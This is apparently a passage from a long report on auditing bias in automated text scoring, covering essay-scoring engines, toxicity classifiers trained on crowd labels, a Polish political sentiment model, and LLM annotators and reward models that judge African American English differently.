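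Wilkens and colleagues' study of a French certification exam shows that collecting many ratings per essay can change how a model compares with human raters. Their main collection has 27,683 essays with two ratings each, and a separate set has 961 essays with 9 to 55 ratings each. In the main collection, individual raters agreed with the reference scores better than the best model did, with a QWK of 0.91 against 0.89. In the separate set, the model agreed better, with a QWK of 0.92 against 0.88 and 0.89 for two randomly chosen raters. Wilkens and colleagues explain that each rater in the main collection had helped determine the reference score, which made the raters look more accurate than they were.

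Adding raters from the same pool does not remove a bias they share. Wilkens and colleagues found no bias by gender, language or task in the 961 essays. This suggests that the models added little bias to the raters' judgements, but it cannot show that the judgements were fair.

An outside outcome might be a student's score on a multiple-choice reading test. Suppose that in both groups, reading scores rise by 10 points for each point of true essay quality. Among students who get a 3.0 from the copying model, group A's essays are worth 3.0 and group B's are worth 3.5, so the group B students score 5 points higher on the reading test. This gap would reveal the deduction. But if the outcome were a grade from teachers with the same prejudice, the gap would shrink or disappear.

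Random error can create this kind of gap without any bias. Suppose unbiased essay scores have a reliability of 0.8, and the true averages are 4 in group A and 3 in group B. Among students who score 3.5, the expected true quality is 3.6 in group A and 3.4 in group B, because scores tend to lie further from their group's average than true quality does. The reading test would then show a 2-point gap. The conditional score difference has the same weakness, since it also compares students with equal but imperfect scores.

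Developers can also look for bias in the human ratings before they train a model. ETS, an American testing organisation, lists stereotyping as a rater error, in which a rater's impression of a group influences the scores of its members. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020), agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy. The article describes a common alternative in which test administrators mix essays that experts have already scored into each rater's work, then retrain or dismiss raters whose scores differ too much from the experts' scores.

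To find group bias, developers need the expert-scored essays to include enough work from each group, or paired versions of the same essay. A gap between the groups' average ratings isn't enough to show bias, since it may reflect real differences in writing. Comparing raters is more informative. If raters receive essays at random and some score group B 0.1 points below group A while others score it 0.9 points below, they can't all be right. But detecting a deduction that every rater makes equally still requires expert scores or paired essays.

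### What guidance asks for and what developers report

The 2012 framework, which Wilkens and colleagues updated in 2026, remains the basis of much current practice. Under this framework, developers should assess the quality of the human scores before using them as a standard, compare machine scores with independent measures, and examine how automation affects different subgroups.

The framework recommends that machine scores relate to independent measures, such as scores on another section of the test, in the same way that human scores do. A model that exactly reproduces the human scores meets this standard even if those scores are biased. To detect copied bias, an auditor must also check whether students from different groups who receive the same essay score do equally well on the independent measure. Wilkens and colleagues did not use independent measures in their own evaluation because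 they had none for the French exam.

Texas compares its engine's scores with human raters' scores by gender, race or ethnicity, economic disadvantage and whether a student is still learning English. The raters score a random tenth of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, so the engine cannot influence them. But the engine learned from human scores in the same testing programme, so the comparison cannot reveal a bias it copied from those scores.

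*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) reports standardized mean differences (SMDs) for subgroups in *PERSUADE*, a collection of 25,996 argumentative essays by American students. For a model trained on the plain text of the essays, the SMD was −0.59 for English learners, −0.51 for students with disabilities, −0.36 for economically disadvantaged students and +0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander students. When Ormerod marked language errors and parts of the argument in the essays, the SMD shrank to −0.54 for English learners and −0.32 for economically disadvantaged students. Ormerod interprets the SMDs as bias that the model introduced.

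That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. Economically disadvantaged students wrote 4,252 of the 10,402 test essays. On this six-point scale, an SMD of −0.36 is about 0.4 points per essay, or 1,700 points in total. The SMD for all students was close to zero, so the other students would need to have gained about 1,400 points. But the model disagreed with the human score on only about 3,400 essays, and its QWK of 0.86 implies that most of these disagreements were of one point. In about nine in ten of them, the model would need to have scored a disadvantaged student lower than the human did or another student higher.

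The figures look more like gaps between each group's average score and the average for all students. Such gaps could come from unequal schooling, biased raters, the model or a combination of these. Even if the figures are differences between machine and human scores, they measure only what the model added, so they would not show inherited bias.

### Why small subgroups make audits uncertain

Ormerod notes that SMDs can be unreliable for small subgroups. The test set included 4,559 white students but only 73 American Indian and Alaska Native students. The number of essays that an auditor needs depends on how closely the machine and reference scores agree. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is *r*, the differences between them have a variance of 2(1 − *r*). To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of size *d* at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

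*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − *r*) / *d*²

essays from the subgroup. With *r* = 0.8, that is 140 essays for an SMD of 0.15, 314 for 0.10 and 1,255 for 0.05. With 73 essays, the 95% margin of error is about 0.145 in either direction, almost as wide as the usual limit. An audit of that size would miss a true SMD of 0.15 nearly half the time, so a result that is not statistically significant says little about whether the model is fair.

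When expert time is limited, scoring more essays is usually better than having more experts score each essay. Suppose the model's own errors have a variance of 0.3 and each expert's have a variance of 0.5. The standard error of the average difference between model and expert scores is 0.06 if nine experts all score the same 100 essays, but 0.03 if they divide 900 essays among themselves. Each expert should score essays from every group, so that one expert's severity does not look like bias against a group.

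Auditing a classifier can require a larger sample because each error rate uses only some of the texts. To detect a difference between false positive rates of 3% and 6% with the same 80% chance, an auditor needs about 750 harmless comments from each group. If a dialect accounts for 1% of comments, a random sample would need about 75,000 harmless comments to include 750 in that dialect. True positive rates are even harder to estimate. If 0.9% of comments are attacks, as in Wulczyn and colleagues' random sample, 1,000 comments in the dialect would contain about nine attacks, so one comment would change the true positive rate by 11 percentage points.

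Testing many subgroups makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40% even if the model treats every group equally. Auditors can choose the most important comparisons in advance and collect more texts from small groups. They should not use the model's own scores to select those texts. If they collect only comments that the model has flagged, for example, they cannot measure how many harmless comments it leaves alone.

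## Audits of classifiers trained on human scores

Researchers who audit a finished model usually cannot change its training labels and observe the effect, so they look for a pattern in the model's output and try to trace it to the people who scored the training texts. The best-known of these audits examine how toxicity classifiers score African American English.

### Dialect and toxicity labels on Twitter

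In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues studied two collections of tweets that many developers have used to train classifiers. Davidson and colleagues released the first in 2017, and Founta and colleagues the second in 2018. Crowdworkers labeled the tweets in both.

Neither collection records who wrote the tweets, so the researchers estimated dialect from the wording. They used a tool that Blodgett and colleagues had built from about 60 million tweets with known locations and American census data on race. For each tweet, it estimates the probability of AAE and of "white-aligned" English, the language typical of mostly white neighbourhoods. The table shows how the AAE probability correlates with each label.

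| Collection | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.06 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.42 |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,163 | −0.41 |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.14 |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.35 |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | −0.10 |
| Founta | None of these | 53,851 | −0.31 |

Annotators were therefore more likely to call a tweet offensive or abusive if its wording resembled AAE. In the Davidson collection, such wording had a slightly negative correlation with the hate speech label, which suggests that annotators mostly labeled these tweets offensive, the milder of the two toxic categories.

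### Errors beyond those in the labels

Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each collection and tested it on tweets they had held back. The next table gives the false positive rate for each label, counting every tweet without that label as a negative.

| Collection | Label wrongly assigned | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
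| Davidson | Neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta | None of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The reference labels here came from the same annotators as the training labels, so a classifier that copied them perfectly would have a false positive rate of zero for both dialects. The gap between 46.3% and 9.0% is therefore on top of any bias in the labels.

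The classifier's accuracy suggests where the addition comes from. It matched the annotators' label on 94.3% of AAE tweets in the Davidson collection and was wrong on 5.7%. If *q* is the share of AAE tweets that annotators did not call offensive, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.463*q* of all AAE tweets as offensive. That cannot exceed 0.057, so *q* is at most 12%, and annotators must have labeled at least 88% of the AAE tweets "offensive". In such training data, even harmless words typical of the dialect are good evidence for the label. When the rest of a tweet is ambiguous, predicting "offensive" for AAE gives the best result in training.

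The 46.3% comes from few tweets. The test set had about 3,700 tweets, so by the same calculation at most about 460, and probably far fewer, were AAE tweets without the offensive label. Some of these had the label "hate speech", and marking those as offensive understates their toxicity. The 46.3% is therefore not the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier flagged, although Sap and colleagues present it as evidence of discrimination.

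### Tests on other tweets

The researchers also ran both classifiers on two collections of tweets without toxicity labels. One had 56 million tweets with estimated dialects. The other had 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, including 3,184 white and 374 African American participants. The figures below are the average probabilities that the classifiers assigned to the main toxic label.

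| Training collection and label | AAE | White-aligned | African American authors | White authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Davidson, offensive | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Founta, abusive | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The probabilities were about 2.1 times as high for African American English (AAE) as for white-aligned English, and about 1.5 times as high for African American authors as for white authors. The second comparison is more convincing because it doesn't rely on estimated dialect. The dialect tool bases its estimates on a tweet's words, so a swearword that is common in Black neighbourhoods raises both the tweet's estimated AAE probability and its toxicity score. One would also expect a smaller gap by race if many African American authors tweet in other varieties of English.

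Without toxicity labels, a higher score for one group is evidence of bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic. Sap and colleagues explicitly assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that testing this assumption would require a deep understanding of each community's norms about profanity. Someone who thinks every swearword is offensive would reject the assumption and might consider part of the score gap accurate.

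Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps with simpler models in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They trained classifiers on five Twitter collections, including the two above, and compared the classifiers' output on 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used language typical of Black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned language.

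The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson collection marked 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second group's as offensive. The classifier trained on the Founta collection marked 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. In the other three collections, the classifiers marked the first group's tweets as sexist or harassing 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as the second group's. These classifiers used only the words and short phrases in their training tweets, so the gaps cannot come from associations in pretraining text.

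A model's output can differ between groups in the opposite direction from its training labels, which a simple account of inherited bias does not explain. The Founta classifier marked 2.8% of the first group's tweets as spam and 1.5% of the second's, but in the Founta labels, spam was slightly less common among tweets that resembled AAE.

### Keyword sampling as a rival explanation

Toxic tweets are rare, so researchers often search for them by keyword. Davidson and colleagues built their 2017 collection from tweets containing terms in Hatebase, an online list of hate-speech vocabulary. Founta and colleagues started with random tweets and added some that had negative sentiment and contained Hatebase terms. These searches could produce a correlation between African American English (AAE) and toxicity even if annotators treated dialects alike.

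Hatebase includes "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which are usually harmless. Suppose a search finds 1,000 AAE tweets, 900 with a swearword and 100 with a harmless term, and 1,000 white-aligned tweets, 500 of each kind. If annotators label every tweet with a swearword offensive and the rest not offensive, the correlation between AAE and "offensive" would be 0.44, slightly more than the 0.42 that Sap and colleagues found.

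The two explanations overlap, however. According to a 1998 study by the linguist Arthur Spears, AAE speakers understand some phrases that contain apparent obscenities as harmless. Annotators who judge a word the same way in every dialect will mislabel those phrases, and a keyword search that collects many of them will make the mistake more common in the training data.

Researchers have tested parts of the keyword explanation in three ways:

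- Sap and colleagues recalculated the correlations after removing all tweets with a given word, one word at a time. Almost all the correlations held. The exception was "hateful" in the Founta collection, where removing two forms of the n-word that many Black speakers use among themselves reduced the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. But removing one word at a time leaves the rest of the keyword list in place.
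- Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word, either one of those forms or the b-word. In most cases the gap between the groups shrank but did not disappear. This controls for how often people use the word, but not for the rest of the tweet.
- In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators called AAE tweets offensive less often when they were told the likely dialect, which suggests that the original labels depended partly on misreading.

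Those two words are also too rare to explain the whole gap. The n-word form appeared in 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. If the 2017 classifier marked all of these tweets as offensive, they would account for about 3.3 points of the 10.8-point gap. Other words on the list could account for more of the gap.

There is strong evidence that classifiers trained on these collections penalise language typical of AAE, but much weaker evidence on how much of the penalty comes from annotators and how much from the choice of tweets. The choice of tweets can severely distort such data. In a third collection, by Waseem and Hovy, two users wrote 70% of the tweets labelled sexist and one user wrote 99% of those labelled racist.

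### Stereotypes in labels and in errors

The Twitter audits start from labels and give little information about the people who assigned them. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, tried to trace bias from annotators' beliefs through the combined labels to a classifier's errors. They used a theory from social psychology that people judge groups mainly by warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they seem) and competence (how capable they seem).

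In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals, on eight-point scales. The researchers averaged the ratings for friendliness, helpfulness and peacefulness to measure warmth, and used the intelligence rating alone for competence. The participants then judged whether 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, were hate speech. The researchers had chosen posts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

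Each additional point in a group's perceived competence was associated with 3% more hate-speech labels on posts about that group, or about 23% more across the 1-to-8 scale. Higher competence ratings were also associated with less disagreement among participants. Perceived warmth had no significant effect on the number of labels or on disagreement. The researchers suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they respect.

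The second study used the labels in the Gab Hate Corpus, where 18 trained annotators had judged 27,665 posts, with at least three judging each post. The researchers estimated society's stereotypes rather than asking these annotators about their own beliefs. They scored each group by how closely the word for it was associated with words for warmth or competence in word vectors computed from Wikipedia. Among the 5,535 posts that mentioned a group, annotators disagreed less when the group scored higher for warmth or competence.

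For hate labels, the result was the reverse of the first study's. Posts that mentioned a group with a high competence score were less likely to be labeled hateful by a majority of annotators. A score 0.1 higher on the similarity scale was associated with about 54% lower odds of a hate label, although the 95% interval runs from 9% to 77%. The researchers point out that the corpus annotators had more training and were mostly young, educated and liberal. Gab users may also attack some groups more than others, in which case the labels could be right. The studies also differed in what they measured, since the first used people's own opinions of a group and the second compared groups by their standing in Wikipedia's language.

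In the third study, the researchers trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab labels: BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and a support vector machine, an older method that here used only weighted word counts. They trained each kind 100 times on a random 80% of the posts and tested it on the rest. All three produced more false positives for groups with low competence scores. Each additional point of competence on the researchers' scale was associated with about 20% fewer false positives for BERT, 14% fewer for RoBERTa and 9% fewer for the support vector machine. Warmth had smaller effects in the same direction. False negatives showed no consistent pattern.

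The support vector machine had no pretraining, so its result suggests that the Gab posts and labels are enough to produce some of the pattern. But they could do so even if annotators didn't apply a stereotype. A classifier will produce more false positives for any group that mostly appears in hateful posts, for the same reason as with AAE. It will also make more errors where annotators disagree, because the majority label is then harder to predict.

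The third study's *p*-values also overstate the evidence. Each post appeared in about 20 of the 100 test sets, so the 798 predictions for the median group word come from about 40 posts. The 13 predictions for "non-binary" probably come from one post. BERT's false positive rate was 3% for "Buddhist" and 100% for several groups, including bisexual people, but rates for rarely mentioned groups could depend on a few posts.

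The three studies found associations with stereotypes at each stage, but they do not trace a single bias through all the stages. The participants in the first study did not label the training data, and the association with hate labels changed direction between the first study and the second.

### Politicians' names in a Polish sentiment model

In *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025) audited a model from their own laboratory and could therefore retrain it. The model scores the emotional tone of Polish political texts from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Its training data came from 10,000 social media texts, each scored by five of a group of 20 psychology students. The students were told to score the emotion in the text, not their own reaction to it.

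The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. A politically unbiased model should score the names about equally. The scores for names alone ranged from 42.3 to 56.6. Politicians from Civic Coalition, a centrist opposition group, scored 5.8 points higher on average than men from the governing coalition, United Right, after adjustment for gender.

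To look for the source, the researchers deleted the 459 training texts that named these politicians, less than 6% of the total, and retrained the model. The table shows the share of the variance in scores that party and gender explained. The last column comes from a later model.

| What the model scored | Original model | After removing texts | Model without access to the words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
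| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% | 7.7% |
| Names in neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| Names in political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% | 10.3% |

The small sample inflates these percentages. The analysis uses five explanatory variables and covers only 22 politicians, because the researchers left out two whom the training texts never named. With a sample this small, random scores would produce a percentage of roughly 24% on average. Adjusted for the number of variables, the figure for names alone fell from 54.7% to 24.0% when the researchers removed the texts. None of the three results for the retrained model was significant at the 5% level.

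Gender also contributes to the 66.5%, although only two of the politicians were women. Party alone explained 48.5%, with a *p*-value of 0.051. The analysis gave more weight to politicians named in more training texts. The number of texts per politician ranged from 0 to 71, so a few people strongly influence the results.

The gap between Civic Coalition and United Right shrank from 5.8 points to 1.6 after the researchers removed texts about these politicians, which is still good evidence that the model learned much of the difference from those texts. The researchers describe the link to the annotations as causal, but they removed the texts and the labels together. If people write more angrily about a governing party, even accurate labels would teach the model to associate its politicians with negative emotion. The researchers also trained only one model under each condition, so some of the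 change could come from random variation between training runs.

Plisiecki and colleagues checked two other explanations, public trust in each politician and the average label of the texts naming the politician. By itself, trust explained 19.5% of the variance, and the average label explained 17.5%. Adding either to the analysis left most of the party differences in place. The researchers concluded that the model reflected neither public opinion nor the tone of the texts.

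The second conclusion does not follow. The average label reflects both the tone of the texts and any annotator bias. If annotators had scored texts about United Right too negatively, those texts' average labels would be lower, and the labels should help explain the model's scores. The weak relationship between the labels and the scores is therefore as much a problem for the researchers' explanation as for the one they reject. The averages may be too imprecise to test either explanation, since half of the politicians had fewer than nine texts.

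Evidence about the annotators' own politics is also thin. According to a 2024 preprint by Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 15 of the 20 annotators answered two questions five months after the labelling. All 15 agreed that gay and lesbian people should be free to live as they wish. Five agreed that the government should reduce income differences, five were neutral and five disagreed.

Relative to United Right's politicians, the model scored Confederation's politicians 6.2 points higher and the Left's 3.0 points higher. If the annotators' social views had determined the scores, the model should have favoured the Left over Confederation, a party of the right and far right. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they supported any ideology, but nobody asked them which party they preferred, so this remains untested.

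The last column of the table comes from *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026). The model in that paper receives an emotion score for each word and the grammatical links between words, but not the words themselves, so it cannot learn a separate score for a politician's name. Party and gender no longer explained a significant share of the variance. This is consistent with the mathematical result that a model cannot reproduce a bias if its features carry no information about it. However, a sample of 22 politicians could miss a moderate bias. The model was also less accurate than an ordinary language model, as its scores correlated with human scores at 0.72, compared with 0.88.

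### Essays that an engine scored higher than its raters did

A model's scores can also differ from human raters' scores in ways that the raters' biases do not explain. ETS uses an engine called e-rater to check human scores on the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes several studies comparing e-rater's scores with human scores. One study used about 1,000 essays on each of 101 topics, each a general statement that test takers had to argue for or against. The table gives average scores on a six-point scale and the difference between them in standard deviations.

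| Test takers | Human raters | e-rater | Standardised difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| Asian, United States | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| White, United States | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

On the GRE, e-rater scored essays much higher than human raters did only for test takers from mainland China, though people sometimes describe it as generous to Asian students in general. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, found the same pattern and thought it especially puzzling because it did not extend to Taiwan. On TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, however, a 2012 study found inflated scores for China, Korea, Taiwan and Hong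 Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

The difference probably arose because coaching schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages of correct but generic prose. Human raters lower the score of an essay that goes off topic, but e-rater often failed to detect this. The difference was smaller on a second kind of task, where students had to criticise a specific argument. This supports the explanation, because generic passages are harder to fit into such an essay.

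ETS researchers also had five experts rescore the 403 essays on which e-rater and the original raters differed most. They concluded that e-rater gave too much credit for length, did not penalize language errors enough and sometimes gave too little credit for content. Essays from mainland China were longer than average and had more language errors, so the first two faults would both raise their scores.

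Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, trace part of the difference between human and e-rater scores to the form of the model. Human raters seemed to follow conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up its features with fixed weights. For example, a rater might give an off-topic essay no more than 2, however long and well organised it is, but in a weighted sum, extra length and better organisation always add points.

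This can happen even when the human scores are unbiased. For most test takers, longer essays with a wider vocabulary are better, so the engine gives those features positive weights. Those weights produce errors in any group where length and vocabulary are less closely related to quality. Test takers in mainland China wrote only about 4% of the essays, so the errors in their scores barely affect the overall average.

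A scoring engine can add a penalty in the same way. In an earlier evaluation that Wendler and Bridgeman include, e-rater scored African American test takers' essays on the argument task up to 0.18 standard deviations below the human scores. If human raters had also scored these essays too low, e-rater's penalty would be added to theirs.

ETS responded by reporting only human scores on the GRE and using e-rater as a check. If e-rater and the first rater differ by more than half a point, a second person scores the essay. This protects test takers from errors that e-rater adds, but not from bias it learned from human scores, because a rater with the same bias would give a similar score and nobody would read the essay again.

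### Tracing a difference to its source

A difference in a model's output can harm people whatever its cause. For example, removing a harmless comment affects its writer in the same way whether the error comes from keyword sampling or from annotators' judgements. But developers need to know the cause to correct the model, and they may not be able to identify it from the output alone.

Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless comments in one dialect and 5% of other harmless comments. Annotators may have misread the dialect, or every label may have been correct but developers found most of their training comments in that dialect by searching for insults. Both causes could produce the same classifier, in which case no test of its output could show which one was responsible. New labels from people who know the dialect would narrow the gap in the first case but not in the second, where developers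 would need to add randomly chosen comments.

Auditors who have the training data can narrow down the likely sources of bias without retraining the model. They can ask people who know the dialect to relabel a random sample of the training comments. If the original annotators labeled many more of the dialect's comments toxic than the new annotators do, and the two panels agree on other comments, label bias becomes the more likely source. If the panels agree on both kinds of comments, auditors should look at how developers selected the texts, what the features measure and what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers would still have to change the labels and retrain the model to measure how much of its error comes from the labels.

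## Audits of large language models used to score text

Many people now score texts with a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, instead of training a classifier. They give the model a text and written instructions, and ask for a label or a score. The model has usually not been trained on human scores for that task, so it cannot have copied the scorers' bias as a trained classifier does, and any bias it has must come from somewhere else.

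### Three possible sources of bias

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. From this text the model can learn to associate a dialect with traits such as poor education. Developers then usually tune the model on human preference ratings, in which raters compare two answers to the same question. Tuning makes answers like the preferred ones more likely, so if the raters dislike a dialect, the model can learn the same bias. The wording of the user's prompt can also make scores harsher or more lenient.

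The prompt is the easiest source to test because anyone can change it while keeping the model and the texts the same. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave five openly available models either a short prompt or one with the full scoring guide. On essays from the *ASAP 2.0* collection, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.39 points below human raters on a six-point scale with the short prompt, but only 0.05 points below with the full guide. On *ELLIPSE*, where the models scored six aspects of writing separately, the full guide made the same model harsher, lowering its scores from 0.66 to 0.83 points below the human raters'. The prompt doesn't explain every gap, since another model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored the *ASAP 2.0* essays 0.68 points below human raters even with the full guide.

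In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) asked 17 models to label Bangla comments for hate speech as an annotator with a stated identity, such as "female", and then repeated the request, changing only the identity. They treat a changed label as evidence of bias. If a model answers consistently when given the same prompt twice, a changed label does show that the prompt affects its answer. But a model told to answer as a woman may only be following instructions, since men and women sometimes label comments differently.

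It is harder to tell whether a bias comes from general training text or from preference ratings. An auditor could score the same texts with a model before and after preference tuning, or tune copies of one model on different people's ratings, as Ali and colleagues did with men's and women's ratings of chatbot answers. For many commercial models, only the developer can run either test.

### Names and dialect in text labelling

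Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 39 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether they are intelligent, lazy or hireable. The texts were 211 short self-introductions with neutral content, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." The models judged each text under a typically white name and under a typically Black, Asian, Arab or Hispanic one.

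In a second experiment, Törnberg prepared 15 introductions and 20 confrontational messages in both standard English and African American English (AAE). The AAE versions had the same content but used up to nine grammatical features of the dialect, such as "ain't" and leaving out "is". The table gives the average difference in "yes" answers, in percentage points. A dash marks a comparison that the published averages do not include.

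| Question | Black names minus white names | AAE minus standard English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Aggressive | +1.2 | – |
| Angry | – | +15.3 |
| Toxic | – | +9.1 |

The effects of names are small. A gap of 1.2 points means one changed answer in about 80 texts, and only 116 of the 2,964 combinations of model, question and group showed a statistically significant gap. Törnberg stresses that the models agree, with 18 of 19 rating people with Black names as more aggressive. But all the models judged the same texts and drew on the same names, so an oddity in the materials could shift every model's ratings in the same direction. The list of Arab names, for instance, includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh.

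The effects of dialect are far larger, but some are better evidence of bias than others. Törnberg argues that AAE is a fully rule-governed variety and that nothing in it justifies a lower rating for professional tone. However, many people take "professional tone" to mean standard English, and human annotators might well have given similar ratings. The toxicity gap is smaller but is stronger evidence of bias, because both versions of a message make the same statements and should be rated equally toxic.

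Names and dialect have opposite effects on hireability ratings. Törnberg suggests that tuning has overcorrected for discrimination by name, which auditors can easily spot, and left discrimination by dialect largely untouched. This explanation fits the results, but all 19 models had already been tuned. It would be stronger if untuned versions rated people with Black names as less hireable.

Törnberg also warns that comparing a model's labels with a small sample of human labels will probably miss these effects. A small sample may contain hardly any AAE, and even a large one would not help if the human annotators reacted to the dialect as the model did.

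### Reward models and African American English

Preference tuning often uses a reward model, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. A reward model is therefore a text scorer trained on human judgements, and label bias can enter it in the same way that it enters a toxicity classifier.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 such models on 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Some preferences came from human annotators, and others from pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The researchers translated the questions and answers into AAE, which they call African American Language, with a set of rules. The models picked the preferred answer about 78% of the time in the original English and 74% in AAE. All 17 did worse in AAE, 12 of them significantly. When one question asked for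 a partner's iPhone PIN, a model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer that gave away the PIN higher in AAE.

All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than the same answers in African American English (AAE), by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the question was in AAE, so a chatbot tuned with these models would learn to answer AAE questions in mainstream English.

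The results were different for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. One reason may be that the rule-based translations are unnatural. In an earlier validation of some of the rules, AAE-speaking students rated the translations 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The models may therefore have penalised unnatural wording as well as dialect. However, the human-written pairs were mostly tweets with no question attached, which reward models don't normally score. Asking AAE speakers to write questions and answers in both dialects would avoid both problems.

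Some of the 17 are chatbots that developers tuned directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Mire and colleagues scored an answer *y* to a question *x* with these as

log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the probability under the tuned model and π₀ the probability under the version before preference tuning. If the earlier version already favoured mainstream English, that preference cancels out, and the score reflects only what the tuning changed. Three of the models have this kind of tuning in their names. Their scores favoured mainstream English by 0.48 to 0.62 standard deviations on the translated pairs, but favoured AAE by 0.14 to 0.49 on the human-written ones. Preference tuning did change how these models treat the two dialects, then, but not in a consistent direction.

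The drop in reward model accuracy on African American English (AAE) doesn't show that the people who gave the preferences were prejudiced. Mire and colleagues found little AAE in the preference data and suggest this partly explains the drop. A model with few examples of a dialect can misjudge it even if every label is fair. To test for label bias, researchers could have AAE speakers redo the preference ratings, train a second reward model on the new ratings and compare the two models.

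### GPT-4o and human essay raters

Researchers at ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 American school essays using the same guide as the human raters but no sample essays. According to The Hechinger Report, which obtained their unpublished 2024 draft, GPT-4o's average score was 2.8 out of 6 and the human average was 3.7. For Asian American students the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. The researchers could not explain the difference.

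GPT-4o rarely gives high scores, which may explain part of the larger gap between human and GPT-4o scores for Asian American students. It gave three sixes, while the human raters gave 732. Suppose it takes 0.9 points off an average essay, plus a third of a point for each point an essay scores above the average. Asian American students' human scores were 0.6 points above the overall average, so their essays would lose an extra 0.2 points regardless of who wrote them. That would account for the whole difference. But the same rule would take less from groups with lower human scores. If the human averages of white, Black and Hispanic students differed, their equal gaps suggest that something else also affected the scores.

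Other systems have erred in the opposite direction. E-rater overscored test takers from mainland China, and a 2021 scoring program based on BERT gave Asian American students higher marks than human raters did on a reading test. Results for one system therefore don't reliably predict results for another.

Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, tested GPT-4o on about 5,200 unpublished essays from *ASAP 2.0*, a collection their team had helped create. Their prompt included a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that receive it. With this prompt, GPT-4o's average score for each group of students was fairly close to the human average. The sample essays may have made GPT-4o less severe than in the ETS comparison, although the essays it scored were also different. It still bunched its scores around 3 and 4. According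 to the prompt, 0.61% of essays get a six, which would be about 32 of these essays, but GPT-4o gave no sixes.

Burleigh and colleagues concluded that bias was minimal, but they counted a difference as practically important only if it reached half a standard deviation, more than three times the limit that Texas applies to its scoring engine. GPT-4o scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander students, and human raters also scored Black students lower. The researchers acknowledge that the gap in human scores could reflect unequal schooling, biased raters or both. Their prompt could also have passed on human bias, because it included sample essays from which GPT-4o could learn what raters reward.

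### Differences in severity that correlation hides

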